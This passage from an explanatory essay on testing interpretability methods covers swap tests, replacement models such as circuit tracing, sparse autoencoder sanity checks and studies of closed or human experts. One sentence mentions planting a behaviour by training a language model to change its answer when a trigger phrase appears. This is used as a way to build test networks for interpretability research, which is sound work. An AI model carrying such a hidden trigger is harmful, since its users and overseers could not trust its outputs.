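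Allowing only linear translations avoids this result, but it relies on the assumption that networks store information linearly, and researchers have found cases where they don't. Running the same search on a randomized copy of the network is a sensible precaution. If an algorithm fits the random copy just as well, the score isn't evidence of what the network learned. Sutter and colleagues also found that perfect scores needed simpler translations as training progressed, so the complexity of the translation is worth reporting with the score.

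*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts causal abstraction as a necessary condition for a valid account but argues that researchers need other criteria too, partly because an all-or-nothing condition gives little help in comparing incomplete accounts. Passing a test that swaps internal values therefore doesn't prove an account valid, just as matching outputs doesn't, but the swap test is much harder to pass. For example, the claim that $L$ holds $y+z$ survived all 1,000 comparisons of outputs but could fail on the first swap.

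### Replacement models

Some researchers study a language model's steps by building an imitation that is easier to read. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, does this for part of a model. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process the information at each position. The researchers trained a replacement for the MLPs to produce the same outputs from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They tested this surrogate in the usual way, by measuring its agreement with the original. With the largest replacement for an 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases.

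The researchers used only fairly hard prompts, for which the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. But a replacement that differs from the original half the time is a doubtful guide to any particular answer.

So to explain an answer to one prompt, they freeze the attention patterns and add a correction at each layer for the difference between the replacement and the original. The corrected version gives exactly the original's output, but only because the researchers built it to do so, and they say this doesn't guarantee that it uses the same mechanism. They then use it to draw a graph of which features influenced which. For example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph shows features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each contributing the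 first letter of its word.

The researchers checked the graphs by changing the activity that corresponds to a feature in the original model. If the graph shows that one feature strongly influences another, suppressing the first should have a large effect on the second. The predicted influence and the measured effect had a rank correlation of 0.72. The researchers also made the same changes in both the corrected replacement and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so a claim about how one feature affects the next is better supported than a claim about a long chain of effects.

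Some of the replacement's steps are known to differ from the original's or to leave out the part of interest. When a prompt required the model to connect Copenhagen with Denmark, a version with a separate replacement for each layer showed a chain of seven steps through Copenhagen features. The main version compressed this chain into features at the first layer. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for the correct option but didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct, because that step depended on attention.

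A later LessWrong post, *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, tested replacements of Anthropic's type on a small logical model whose workings were known. The replacements turned a calculation with several steps into a sum of one-step calculations. Their outputs still matched the model's, but they no longer showed the steps the model actually took. The usual training penalty for having too many active features encouraged this, because a shortcut needs fewer of them. The post also reports preliminary signs of the same problem in real language models.

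A replacement model can be a good source of hypotheses about a network if someone then tests them on the network itself. Readable features may not improve a reader's predictions, since none of the activation-reading tools did in the CHIVE experiments.

### Experts whose workings are known

All these tests would be easier to judge if investigators already knew how the expert worked. They did with Rorer's programmed judges in 1971, and researchers can now build neural networks for which they know the answer too. One way is to compile a network by translating a written algorithm directly into weights. Another is to train a network until swaps inside it have the same effects as the corresponding swaps in a chosen algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues did this with their two-unit network, and a single training step raised its interchange intervention accuracy from 81.25% to 100%. A third is to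 plant a behaviour, for example by training a language model to change its answer whenever a certain phrase appears.

These experts suit tests of different claims. Researchers know every step of a compiled network. When they plant a behaviour, they know what triggers it but may not know how the network produces it, so they can check claims about what the behaviour depends on but not about how it is produced. A network trained with swaps has the chosen steps in the chosen place, although other accounts might fit it as well.

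Artificial data can serve a similar purpose for tools that read activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers formed by adding about 20 features. They gave four types of sparse autoencoder the correct total number of features and the correct number active at once, then counted how many of the true features each type found.

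In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. This score is $R^2$, which measures fidelity to the activations.

| Type of autoencoder | Variance explained | True features found |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 71% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | 71% | 7% to 9% |

The features they found were almost all common ones. Like an agreement rate, an average over many cases gave little weight to rare ones. When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance.

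The researchers then trained autoencoders on activations from real language models, where nobody knows the true features, and kept some parts of each autoencoder at or near random values. These autoencoders did about as well as normal ones on the standard measures, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how well people or models could interpret the features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for how precisely the features could be used to edit the model's behaviour. High scores on these measures are therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

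Results from artificial experts may not fully apply to naturally trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues assumed that a network represents each concept as a fixed direction and that each activation is the sum of a few of these directions. They also drew the directions at random, whereas related concepts in a real model may have related directions. Real activations could therefore be easier or harder to take apart. Compiled networks often keep each step in its own place, which makes the steps easier to find than in an ordinarily trained network.

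Méloux and colleagues discuss the same doubt about their own tiny networks. They accept that the problems might not occur in large language models, but argue that anyone who thinks they don't has to show why. That seems right when a method fails. If it can't find the steps of a simple network, its users need a reason to trust it on a complicated one. Success on a simple network is weaker evidence, because the method may depend on the network being simple.

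Investigators also need to be sure that they know how the expert works, not just the rule behind the data. The tests on molecules by Zheng and colleagues were weak in this respect.

### When the expert is closed or human

The tests differ greatly in the access they require.

| Test | What the investigator needs | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Recorded inputs and outputs | The explanation predicts the expert's behaviour on similar cases |
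| Changing the input | Answers to new inputs | The output depends on the features named |
| Randomizing the weights | A copy of the network with weights that can be changed | The method of explanation responds to what the network learned |
| ROAR | The training data and the means to train many new networks | The features named carry information that a network could learn to use |
| Interchange interventions | The ability to record and overwrite internal values | The network's steps match the explanation at the places tested |
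| Replacement model | Internal values for a large amount of data, and the means to train the replacement | Its graphs are worth testing on the original |
| Expert with known workings | The ability to build or train an expert | The method of explanation works on experts of that kind |

Someone outside the company that owns a model can usually carry out only the first two tests and the last. The same is true of someone studying a doctor. An outsider could list swaps and the results an explanation predicts for them, then ask the company to run the swaps. This would work only if the company agreed and reported the results honestly.

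Investigators can also train an open network to imitate the closed expert and then examine the imitation. As with replacement models, what they find in the imitation may not be true of the expert. The problem is worse here because nobody can test the finding inside the expert.

The last test in the table is more promising because it doesn't require opening the expert being explained. Before using a formula to explain how doctors diagnose heart failure, an investigator could repeat Rorer's simulation with the same patient descriptions. They could also ask real doctors to follow a stated rule for 50 cases and see whether the formula recovers it. This would be more realistic than the simulation because the doctors would make occasional mistakes, as they do in their own work. If the formula can't distinguish a doctor who adds up the evidence from one who stops at the first clear sign, it shouldn't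 be used to support either description of a doctor whose method is unknown.

What a doctor chooses to read can reveal the doctor's method, as it can for the judges of medical school applicants. An investigator can log these choices by hiding each part of a patient's record until the doctor asks for it. Hiding the information may change how the doctor works, and looking at a test result isn't the same as using it. But the log can still refute an explanation's claim about the doctor's steps, even if the explanation predicts every diagnosis.
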